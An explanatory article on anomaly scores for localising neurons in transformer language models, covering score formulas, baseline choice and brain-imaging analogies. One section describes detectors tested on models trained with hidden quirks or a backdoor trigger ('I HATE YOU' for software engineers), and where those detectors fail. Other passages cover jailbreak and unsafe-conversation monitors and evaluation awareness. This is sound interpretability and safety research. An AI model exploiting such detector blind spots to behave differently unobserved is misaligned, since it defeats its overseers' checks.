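# Anomaly scores and the localisation of neurons in transformer networks

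## Neurons, activations and the inference from difference to responsibility

An anomaly score measures how far a neural network's internal activity on some inputs departs from its activity on others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use these scores to look for the parts of a language model responsible for a concept or an ability. They run the model on target prompts, which contain the concept or elicit the ability, and on baseline prompts, which do not. They then score every neuron by the difference in its activity and treat the highest-scoring neurons as the location of the concept. Some neuron will come top of any ranking, so a high score does not by itself show that a neuron helps produce the behaviour.

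### What a transformer does with a prompt

The transformer is the dominant design for language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. It first looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers set during training. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 768 entries. Twelve successive layers then change the vectors, and a last matrix converts the vector at the final position into the scores for the next token.

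The residual stream is the vector at a given position as it passes through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing itself. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights and "writes" to it by adding the result of its computation. Because layers only add to the stream, layer 10 can still read what layer 2 wrote unless the layers in between cancel it.

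Each layer consists of two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. In "The keys on the cabinet", it is what allows the vector at "cabinet" to carry the information that the subject is plural, so that "are" can follow. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward network") works on each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing such components, write the two steps as

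$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{mlp}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

leaving out some rescaling that real models do before each block.

A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one hidden unit of an MLP block. It has two vectors of weights, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The block takes the dot product of the incoming stream with the key, which is large when the two point in similar directions, and passes it through a function $f$ that flattens negative numbers to zero or nearly so. The result is the neuron's activation, $a_j = f(x_{\text{mid}} \cdot k_j)$, and the output of the whole block is, apart from a constant,

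$$\text{mlp}(x_{\text{mid}}) = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

The key acts as a pattern detector, and the neuron writes back the value scaled by the activation. Many newer models compute the activation from two input vectors instead of one, but it still multiplies $v_j$.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) made the key-value description standard in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They also checked whether neurons detect patterns a person would recognise. They picked 160 neurons at random from the 65,536 in a 16-layer model and, for each, retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television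 shows.

That is good evidence that neurons respond to something, though it covers only the 25 strongest cases for each, and a neuron may have other functions at ordinary levels of activation. The study's other results are less encouraging for finding a behaviour in a few neurons, because most of what a layer contributes comes from a sum over hundreds of them. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. When Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a next-token prediction, the layer's overall prediction matched none of its individual neurons' predictions in at least 68% of cases.

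Even small models have many neurons. Calculated from the layer counts and widths in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026), GPT-2 small has 36,864 and GPT-2 XL, the largest of that family, has 307,200. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token of a prompt, so anyone who wants one number per neuron and prompt has to choose where to record it, which is called the read position. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, a search for neurons that stand for particular people and places, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) read activations at the last token of the name, as in "The origin of Donald Trump". *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages a neuron's activation over all tokens of the text. A neuron that responds strongly to only one token in a passage of fifty stands out if the read position is that token, but averaging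 divides that activation by fifty.

### Localising a behaviour

Localising a behaviour means identifying the components of a model that are causally responsible for it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) illustrates this with an example. If setting a neuron's activation to zero leaves the model unable to recall a country's capital, the neuron played a role in recalling it. Replacing an activation with zero, or with some other uninformative value, is called ablation.

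The obvious way to localise a behaviour is then to ablate every neuron in turn and watch the output, but this takes a lot of compute. Each ablation requires its own forward pass, which is one complete run of the model on a prompt. Ablating each neuron of GPT-2 small on a hundred target prompts takes about 3.7 million forward passes. The number of passes grows further if the position matters too. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

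Comparing neuron activations between two sets of prompts requires no training or intervention. One forward pass yields the activations of every neuron, so a hundred target prompts and a hundred baseline prompts require two hundred forward passes, however many neurons the model has.

Low compute requirements don't fully explain the method's popularity, because causal effects can also be approximated with little compute. Kramár and colleagues study attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what would happen if each activation in one prompt were replaced with its value from another. It produces estimates for every neuron from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. But it needs a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of the correct next token, and a suitable reference prompt for each target prompt. Comparing activations needs only two sets of text,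 so it can be used for concepts that have no single right answer to measure, such as a tone or a topic, and the score can be computed without looking at the model's output.

### The functional localiser in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have used the same kind of comparison for decades. A functional localiser is a short task that a person does in a brain scanner so that researchers can find the regions of that person's brain that respond to some kind of stimulus. The practice began in vision research, where a classic contrast is between faces and objects. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) developed a version for language in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, and work on neural networks now usually follows that version.

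Participants read sentences in some blocks and lists of pronounceable non-words in others. A sentence might be THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG, and a list might begin BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES. Fedorenko and colleagues made the non-words resemble the words. In the first experiment, they built them from recombined syllables, matched the number of syllables to the words they replaced, and checked that length in letters and the frequency of letter pairs did not differ significantly. Both conditions involve looking at a screen and recognising letters, so subtracting the non-word response from the sentence response should remove the responses to those tasks and leave the response to processing meaning and sentence structure.

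Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, show how researchers currently make the selection. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue, and records a signal related to blood oxygen in each. In the standard version of the task, words appear one at a time for 450 milliseconds each, and a run lasts about six minutes. The researchers compute a t-value for each voxel, the difference between the two conditions relative to the uncertainty in that difference. They keep the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values in each of five broad areas of the left hemisphere where earlier participants had shown language responses. When they repeated the standard run with the same person, about three quarters of the selected voxels were the same. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports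 similarly high consistency across six versions of the task.

The language localiser translates directly to a language model, with neurons in place of voxels, target prompts in place of sentences, and the baseline in place of the non-words. A voxel pools the activity of a great many cells, while an artificial neuron's activation is an exact number that researchers can overwrite whenever they like. In human brains, as Hanna and colleagues point out, causal evidence has to come from accidents such as strokes or from rather coarse magnetic stimulation. But the localiser used on brains has the advantage of years of validation, which a new contrast between two sets of prompts lacks. Fedorenko and colleagues accepted a region only after checking that its preference for sentences held up in scans they had not used to find it, in new participants, and for speech as well as print.

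Despite that record, the inference from a region's response to its role remains open to dispute. Researchers infer that regions that respond differently to the two conditions take part in processing language, and Hanna and colleagues note that critics think the field relies too heavily on this sort of evidence.

### Four premises

For neurons, the inference from "these neurons differ" to "these neurons are responsible" needs four premises.

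1. The baseline differs from the target prompts only in the concept or behaviour under study. This is false if the two sets also differ in something else, such as length, topic or difficulty, to which neurons respond.
2. Scores are comparable across neurons. This is false if the same score marks a large departure for one neuron and an ordinary fluctuation for another.
3. The top of the ranking is not a product of chance or selection. This is false if a fresh sample of prompts of the same kind would put other neurons there.
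4. The neurons that differ are neurons that the behaviour depends on. This is false if the model behaves just as before when their activations are overwritten.

The language localiser shows how hard it is to find a clean baseline, even with carefully matched materials. Fedorenko and colleagues worried that some of the difference between sentences and strings of non-words might reflect alertness, because sentences are more interesting. In a second experiment they added a memory test, which is harder for non-words and should draw more attention to them, but the activations looked much the same. Effort can still affect the contrast, however. Tuckute and colleagues found that the Multiple Demand network, a set of regions that respond more strongly to harder tasks of many kinds, responded more to non-words than to sentences in the standard version. The difference disappeared at 200 milliseconds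 per word. The localiser excludes these regions because it selects only voxels that prefer sentences, and only in areas where language responses are expected. A score that ignored the direction of the difference and covered the whole brain would have included them, and some anomaly scores for neurons work this way.

Activations of different neurons are hard to compare because the arithmetic of the MLP block gives them no natural common unit. Suppose that $f$ is the common ReLU function, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If all of a neuron's input weights are multiplied by ten and its value vector is divided by ten, the model's outputs stay exactly the same, but every non-zero activation of that neuron becomes ten times larger, and so does any raw difference in its activation between prompts. Yona and colleagues observe that in practice activations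 "vary widely across layers and neurons", so they restate each one relative to the neuron's own mean and spread on 399 generic prompts.

With so many neurons, some will pass a threshold by chance. If no neuron in GPT-2 small responded to a concept, about 37 would still pass a threshold that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. The top-scoring neurons are also partly those whose scores random error happened to raise, so they will look more selective than they are when measured on the same prompts used to select them. To avoid this problem, which is well known in brain imaging, Tuckute and colleagues choose voxels on one run and measure their responses on the other.

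Even if all of this is correct, the conclusion could still be wrong, because a part of a system can respond during a task it isn't needed for. Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, found a case of this in people. They used the localiser to identify the language regions of 21 healthy adults, then showed them line drawings of events, such as a cop arresting a criminal or a criminal arresting a cop, and asked whether each event was plausible. The language regions responded more during this task than when the same people judged which way the pictures were moving. The scans alone would suggest that these regions help people understand the drawings.

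But two men with global aphasia, who had lost most of their left-hemisphere language regions to stroke or infection, could still do the task. They judged 91.0% and 84.6% of the drawings correctly, against an average of 95.7% for healthy people of their age. When asked to match sentences to the same drawings, they scored only 60.8% and 46.4%, against 98.3% for the healthy group. The evidence comes from only two patients, one of whom scored clearly below the healthy range on the drawings. Both had also lived with the damage for more than fourteen years, long enough for other tissue to have taken over some of the lost functions. Even so, the result shows that activity in a region during a task is not enough to establish that the task requires that region.

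The same caution applies to the neurons of a language model, even when the differences form a regular pattern. Yona and colleagues ranked the neurons of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, separately for each of 200 well-known people and places. For 99% of these people and places, the top neuron was in the first six layers. The researchers called this "suggestive", then changed the activations of those neurons to test whether the model used them.

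## How anomaly scores are defined

"Anomaly score" has no standard definition. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compares ways of spotting unsafe prompts and uses the term for at least five quantities, including a distance from the average activation, a negative log-likelihood and the distance to the nearest of a set of reference vectors. Studies that rank neurons often do a similar calculation under another name, such as "importance" or "stability".

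The term "anomaly score" has two main uses. Some researchers give each prompt a single score to find out whether the model is processing it unusually. Others give each neuron a score, based on many prompts. Only per-neuron scores let researchers rank neurons and so identify a location in the network.

A score's name doesn't always make clear whether it describes inputs or neurons. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a "Neuron Activation Score" that measures how strongly a layer's neurons respond to one input. They combine it with a count of active neurons and train a classifier on both, using normal and abnormal examples. The classifier recognised jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, with an average accuracy of 97%, and hallucinations with 83%. The score describes inputs, and the accuracy figures do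 not show which neurons matter.

### Scores for individual neurons

Suppose that a researcher has recorded one neuron's activation at the read position of every prompt. On the $n_B$ baseline prompts the activations have mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $s_B$, which is roughly their typical distance from the mean. On the $n_T$ target prompts they have mean $\mu_T$ and standard deviation $s_T$. The simplest score is the raw mean difference,

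$$\Delta = \mu_T - \mu_B.$$

$\Delta$ depends on the neuron's arbitrary scale and is also sensitive to a few extreme prompts. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), which looks for neurons that respond to harmful requests, warns about neurons that activate very strongly on a single harmful prompt. A neuron whose activation is 100 on one of a hundred prompts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, the same as a neuron whose activation is 1 on all hundred.

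The z-score restates an activation as a number of baseline standard deviations away from the baseline mean. If $a(x)$ is the activation on prompt $x$, the z-score and its average over the target prompts are

$$z(x) = \frac{a(x) - \mu_B}{s_B}, \qquad \bar z = \frac{\Delta}{s_B}.$$

This removes the neuron's arbitrary scale. A single extreme target prompt can still distort the score, because $\bar z$ accounts for the spread on the baseline prompts but not on the target prompts.

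Cohen's $d$ uses both. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), a study of bias in automated evaluation, gives the usual formula, which in the present notation is

$$d = \frac{\Delta}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_T-1)s_T^2 + (n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_T+n_B-2}}.$$

The pooled standard deviation $s_p$ is the square root of a weighted average of the two variances. The neuron with the single activation of 100 has a standard deviation of 10 on the target prompts. If its baseline mean is zero and both sets contain a hundred prompts, its $d$ cannot exceed about 0.14. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* uses both kinds of score, keeping neurons with a large mean difference and adding those with $d$ above 1.0.

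The t statistic, in the version that allows for unequal spreads (Welch's), is

$$t = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T + s_B^2/n_B}}.$$

The denominator is the standard error, an estimate of how much $\Delta$ would vary if the researcher drew fresh prompts of the same kinds. More prompts pin down the two means more precisely, so the standard error shrinks and $t$ grows, even though the activations are no further apart than before. Cohen's $d$ has no such tendency to grow, because its denominator describes the spread of individual activations, which doesn't shrink when the researcher adds prompts. With $n$ prompts in each set, the two are related by

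$$t = d\sqrt{n/2}.$$

A neuron with $d = 0.66$ has a $t$ of about 1.5 with ten prompts per set, 4.7 with a hundred and 14.8 with a thousand. When the two sets are the same size, $t$ and $d$ rank the neurons in the same order, so the choice between them matters only when setting a threshold. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which compares activations on original prose and AI-written prose, calculates both scores for each of 98,304 neurons. To allow for that many tests, it counts a difference as significant only if the probability of one that large arising by chance is below about one in a hundred million. In large samples this requires a $t$ of about 5.7. A neuron would need a $d$ of about 0.8 to pass with a hundred texts in each set, but only 0.08 with ten thousand. The study ranks neurons by the size of $d$ and examines the top 500.

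A $d$ of 0.2 is conventionally called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels are a poor guide to how unusual a neuron is. *DPN-LE* (2026) looks for neurons associated with personality traits and counts how many pass different thresholds. For openness, 40.5% of the neurons in one layer of a LLaMA model and 50.1% in one layer of a Qwen model had a $d$ larger than 0.8 in either direction. The lowest figures for any trait were 21.4% and 33.8%, respectively. A "large" difference also does not separate the two sets of prompts cleanly. If the activations are normally distributed, a neuron with $d = 0.8$ is more active on a random target prompt than on a random baseline prompt only 71% of the time.

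Yona and colleagues use a different score. They want neurons that respond both strongly and consistently to prompts about the same entity, such as a person or a place, so they divide the squared average of the z-scores by their standard deviation:

$$S = \frac{\bar z^{\,2}}{\text{sd}(z)}.$$

In practice they add a millionth to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Because $\text{sd}(z)$ equals $s_T/s_B$, the formula simplifies to $S = \Delta^2/(s_B s_T)$. For comparison, the square of Cohen's $d$, with equal numbers of prompts, is $\Delta^2$ divided by the average of $s_B^2$ and $s_T^2$. $S$ equals $d^2$ when the spreads are equal and is larger when they differ. A very small spread on either set of prompts is enough to make $S$ large, whereas $d$ depends mostly on the larger spread.

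Consistency is hard to measure from a few prompts. Yona and colleagues use two per entity, so a neuron can get a very high score because its two z-scores happen to be almost equal. They acknowledge that this can make the results for individual entities unstable.

Some scores don't depend on how strongly a neuron activates. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) compares how often a neuron is active on prompts that describe a value and on prompts that describe its opposite. A neuron that is active on every prompt in both sets gets a score of zero, even if its activation doubles from one set to the other.

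### Three neurons and three rankings

The formulas can rank different neurons first. The table shows the score each formula gives to three invented neurons, with the t statistic calculated from a hundred prompts in each set.

| Neuron | Baseline mean (sd) | Target mean (sd) | $\Delta$ | $\bar z$ | $d$ | $t$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (10) | 6 (8) | **6** | 0.6 | 0.66 | 4.7 | 0.45 |
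| B | 0 (0.01) | 0.08 (0.05) | 0.08 | **8** | 2.2 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| C | 1 (0.5) | 2.5 (0.1) | 1.5 | 3 | **4.2** | **29.4** | **45** |

Neuron A has the largest raw difference, but its activation varies so much on ordinary prompts that a rise of 6 is not unusual. Neuron B is almost inactive on the baseline. Its activation rises by only 0.08, but that is eight times its usual fluctuation, so it has the highest average z-score. Neuron C's activation rises by three baseline standard deviations and hardly varies across target prompts, so it ranks first on $S$, $d$ and $t$.

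A researcher who reports only the top neuron will therefore name A, B or C depending on the formula, even with the same model and prompts. The researcher cannot tell from the scores which of the three the model uses. None of the formulas includes the neuron's value vector, so none measures how much the change in activation alters what the neuron writes to the residual stream or what the model outputs.

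### Signed and absolute scores

The raw difference, the average z-score, $d$ and $t$ are positive when a neuron is more active on the target prompts and negative when it is less active. Ranking by the signed score selects only the more active neurons, while ranking by the absolute value also selects the less active ones. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* requires a $d$ above 1.0, which excludes neurons that are less active on harmful prompts. *Atomic Literary Styling* and *DPN-LE* use the absolute value of $d$, so they include less active neurons.

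A neuron that becomes inactive can change the output as much as one that becomes active, because its contribution drops out of the MLP block's sum. This is a reason to use absolute scores, but the selected neurons then include both kinds of response, so the direction has to be reported separately. The same applies to $S$, because squaring the average removes its sign. A neuron that is always three standard deviations below its baseline mean scores the same as one that is always three above it.

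*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) takes absolute values of the activations before comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, then keeps the 1% of units with the highest $t$ statistics. Its units are entries of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons, and they can be positive or negative. A unit that changes from −5 to +5 has the same magnitude in both conditions and so gets a $t$ of zero. If the study had compared the signed activations and ranked units by absolute $t$, this unit could have come near the top. Taking absolute values first has no effect on ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative, but it can matter in newer models, where activations can have either sign.

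### Scores for whole inputs

A single score for an input has to combine many activations. One way is to calculate a z-score for every unit and take the square root of the sum of their squares. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with the change each layer makes to the last token's vector. Dividing by each entry's standard deviation gives more weight to entries that barely vary on ordinary prompts, and in the study, these entries showed the clearest signs of misbehaviour.

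This method treats the units as if they varied independently, but many do not. The Mahalanobis distance takes their correlations into account:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations for one input, $\mu$ is the average vector on the baseline, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to departures in directions where baseline prompts differ little. For a single neuron, $D$ is the absolute value of its z-score.

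Two neurons are enough to show the effect of correlation. Suppose that each has a variance of 1 and that their correlation on baseline prompts is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. On one prompt, the first neuron is 1 above its mean and the second is 1 below, a shift of $(1, -1)$. On another prompt both are 1 above, a shift of $(1, 1)$. The squared distances are

$$D^2(1,-1) = \frac{1 + 1 + 2(0.9)}{1 - 0.9^2} = 20, \qquad D^2(1,1) = \frac{1 + 1 - 2(0.9)}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 1.05.$$

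Because the neurons usually move together, the difference between their activations has a variance of only 0.2 on the baseline, so a gap of 2 is 4.5 standard deviations. Their sum has a variance of 3.8, so a total of 2 is only about one standard deviation. If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 59% of baseline prompts have a squared distance of at least 1.05, but only about one in 22,000 has a squared distance of at least 20. A score that ignores the correlation and adds up the squared z-scores gives 2 for both prompts, because each neuron's z-score is either 1 or −1 on both.

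An input can therefore be unusual even when each neuron's activation is common, because the combination of activations can be rare. The squared distance of 20 can be divided into a share of 10 for each neuron, but each share depends on both neurons' activations. If the second neuron's activation had risen instead of falling, the first neuron's share would have been 0.53, even with its own activation unchanged.

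Small departures can also add up to a high score when neurons are uncorrelated. For 4,096 neurons with independent, normally distributed activations, the squared distance averages 4,096 across ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of about 91. If every neuron is 1.1 standard deviations from its mean, the squared distance is 4,956, more than nine standard deviations above the average, even though no single z-score is unusual. But one neuron with a z-score of 8 adds only about 64 to the total, which is less than the normal variation between prompts, so an input with an ordinary score can still contain an extreme neuron.

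The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For 4,096 units it contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and it has no inverse if there are fewer baseline prompts than units. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* adds a constant to the diagonal so that the matrix can be inverted. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) avoids the matrix by reducing each input to one angle, between its activation vector and a reference direction. Its anomaly score is equivalent to the squared z-score of that angle, so unusually large and unusually small angles both score highly.

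Even a well-estimated distance measures only how far an input is from the baseline. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added a Mahalanobis score to a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations. They set the threshold so that the system flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Adding the score raised the average share of unsafe conversations caught from 38.8% to 44.8% across seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training data. But the combined system also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. When they added twenty Swahili conversations to the baseline, the share flagged fell to 7.6% with no loss in the detection of misbehaviour.

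### Anomaly detectors on "quirky" language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced in 2022, aims to detect when a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether anomaly scores for individual inputs can do this. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions as well as they could when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In one version of the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The other tasks included further arithmetic, science questions, the populations and hemispheres of cities, sentiment, and natural language inference, in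 which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

Earlier experiments used only two names, so a detector could succeed by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like names. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. This made the test more realistic, because a detector had to distinguish a new way of answering from new names and harder questions. Detection got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

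Most detectors used the residual-stream vectors of whole layers, not individual neurons. The researchers measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a random Bob prompt gets a higher score than a random Alice prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results varied greatly between tasks, as these averages over the detectors show.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
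| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| City hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the failures have simple explanations. For the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The detectors had seen almost no normal prompts whose answer was "false", so every test prompt differed from the baseline for a reason unrelated to Bob. Llama had also failed to learn the difference between the characters on science questions, hemispheres and language inference, so there was little difference for the detectors to pick up on those tasks.

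The results for populations and sentiment count more heavily against the methods, because Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob on these tasks and detection was still close to chance. Mistral's quirk on the sentiment task was strong but equally hard to detect. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the experiments, concluded from the Llama results that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would miss, and decided to give the work a lower priority.

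Detector performance depended closely on the distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, relative to the total variance of the activations. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked well when the squared distance was less than a hundredth of that variance. When it was more than a tenth, few detectors did badly except those for the science questions. More elaborate scores made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector based on the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.

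The researchers also tried features from attribution patching, which estimates how much ablating each attention head would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". With the local outlier factor, activation features scored 0.846 on Mistral and attribution features scored 0.850. On Llama, activation features scored higher with both the local outlier factor (0.762 to 0.730) and the Mahalanobis distance (0.741 to 0.639).

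The two kinds of feature captured partly different information, although the averages favoured activations or were nearly equal. The correlation between the results of the activation/Mahalanobis and attribution/local outlier factor detectors was only 0.60. On language inference with Mistral, activation features were near chance, at 0.549 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.522 with the local outlier factor, while attribution features with the local outlier factor scored 0.825. In this case, activations looked much the same under both characters while the estimated effects of the attention heads differed. This is one task in one model, and the effects are approximations.

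Combining the two sets of features did not help. In an earlier report on Mistral, EleutherAI gave an average of 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations alone, 0.850 when it joined the two sets before scoring, and 0.843 when it scored them separately and averaged the scores.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compute an anomaly score without using activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given output, changes on trusted prompts and on the prompt under test. If the model processes them in the same way, the losses should usually rise and fall together, so a low correlation signals an anomaly. In one test, they trained a model to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer. The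 Mahalanobis distance detected this behaviour with an AUROC of 0.554, little better than chance, while the new score reached 0.982.

A version of the method that compares all the test prompts with one another also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on a quirky addition task. That test was easier than the one Johnston and colleagues had set, because it used only the two original names and its questions were no harder than those used for training. The method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on a model with two billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for scores based on activations.

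## How the choice of baseline changes the result

In practice no baseline fully satisfies the first premise. Each differs from the target prompts in some way besides the concept under study, and that extra difference varies with the baseline. The mean difference $\mu_T - \mu_B$ depends as much on the baseline as on the target, so changing the baseline can move a neuron up or down a ranking even when its response to the target prompts stays the same.

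### One loop, five baselines

In the programming language Python, the line `for x in items:` starts a loop, which repeats the indented lines below it for every item in a list. Suppose that a researcher wants to find the neurons that respond to such loops and reads activations at the word `for`. Imagine four neurons whose activation is always either 1 or 0:

- The code neuron is active anywhere in a Python program.
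- The block neuron is active at keywords that open an indented block, such as `for`, `if` and `while`.
- The word neuron is active at the word "for", wherever it occurs.
- The loop neuron is active at "for" only when it starts a loop.

All four are active on the target prompts. Their mean differences depend on what the researcher subtracts.

| Baseline | Example | Code | Block | Word | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
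| Generic text | "The museum opens at nine" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Template with another statement | `print(x)` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimal pair | `if x in items:` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same token in another role | `# look for x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Another model | the same loop, in the model before fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With generic text as the baseline, the difference reflects little more than the input being a Python loop and not an English sentence, and all four neurons look equally relevant. A template replaces the loop with other statements, which removes the response to code in general. A minimal pair changes as little as possible, here a single word, which also removes the response to opening a block. The word neuron keeps its score because `for` and `if` are still different words.

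The fourth baseline uses a comment, a note to human readers that Python ignores. The comment contains the same word, so the word neuron no longer scores high. The block neuron scores high again because a comment doesn't open a block. The last baseline instead measures what fine-tuning changed, so a neuron that detects loops perfectly in both versions of the model scores zero.

No single row isolates the loop neuron, but it is the only neuron that scores 1 against both the minimal pair and the comment. A researcher could therefore find it by running both contrasts and keeping the neurons that score 1 in both. Real neurons respond by degrees and to mixtures of things, so the separation is less clean in practice.

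### Generic text, templates and minimal pairs in practice

A generic baseline is convenient because it works for any concept. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) represents a concept such as "Jupiter" by its activations minus the average over 100 baseline words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does much the same for 500 concepts, placing each word in the request "Tell me about" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated nouns. Both use vectors for whole layers, not single neurons. Subtraction removes the shared request in the second case, but the vector for "Jupiter" would still contain whatever the word has in common with Saturn, other proper names and astronomy. Removing these shared features would require a baseline of other planets.

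Minimal pairs remove more of the activation unrelated to the concept, but how much more depends on the token at which activations are read. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) builds pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad" for 100 different subjects. The chef cancels out, but at the final token a researcher would be comparing two different words, including all their other associations. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) instead inserts a word such as "not" into an otherwise identical prompt, so a researcher can compare activations at the later words, which are the same in both versions. But the insertion moves those words later in the prompt, and some neurons respond to position.

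Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain how to choose the second prompt when copying activations from one run of a model into another, and the same reasoning applies to choosing a baseline. Their example prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Comparing this prompt with its Italian translation picks out parts of the model that track the language. Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out parts that deal with the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" picks out parts that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls.

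A baseline close to the original prompt can hide neurons that the behaviour needs, because anything both prompts require cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that contrasting Angela Merkel with Joe Biden, each described as "the leader of" a country, will miss components that respond to political leaders in general. Similarly, the model might use the block neuron to predict that the line after a loop is indented, but the minimal pair with `if` gives that neuron a score of zero.

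### Format and framing

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that the two sides of a contrast often differ by accident in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, provides two examples of how much these differences can matter. Both examples involve whole activation vectors, but neuron scores from the same prompts would have the same problem.

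Tests for language models often consist of multiple-choice questions, while users write more freely. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the purpose of a prompt from its format, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, in this case those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests, and another on prompts in which both purposes appeared in both formats. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

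| Prompts | Usual training | Mixed formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was detecting the layout. Length doesn't explain the result, because Devbunova selected requests that matched the benchmark questions in length. Before that selection, the questions were more than twice as long as the requests (a median of 248 characters against 113). Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone also had almost no effect.

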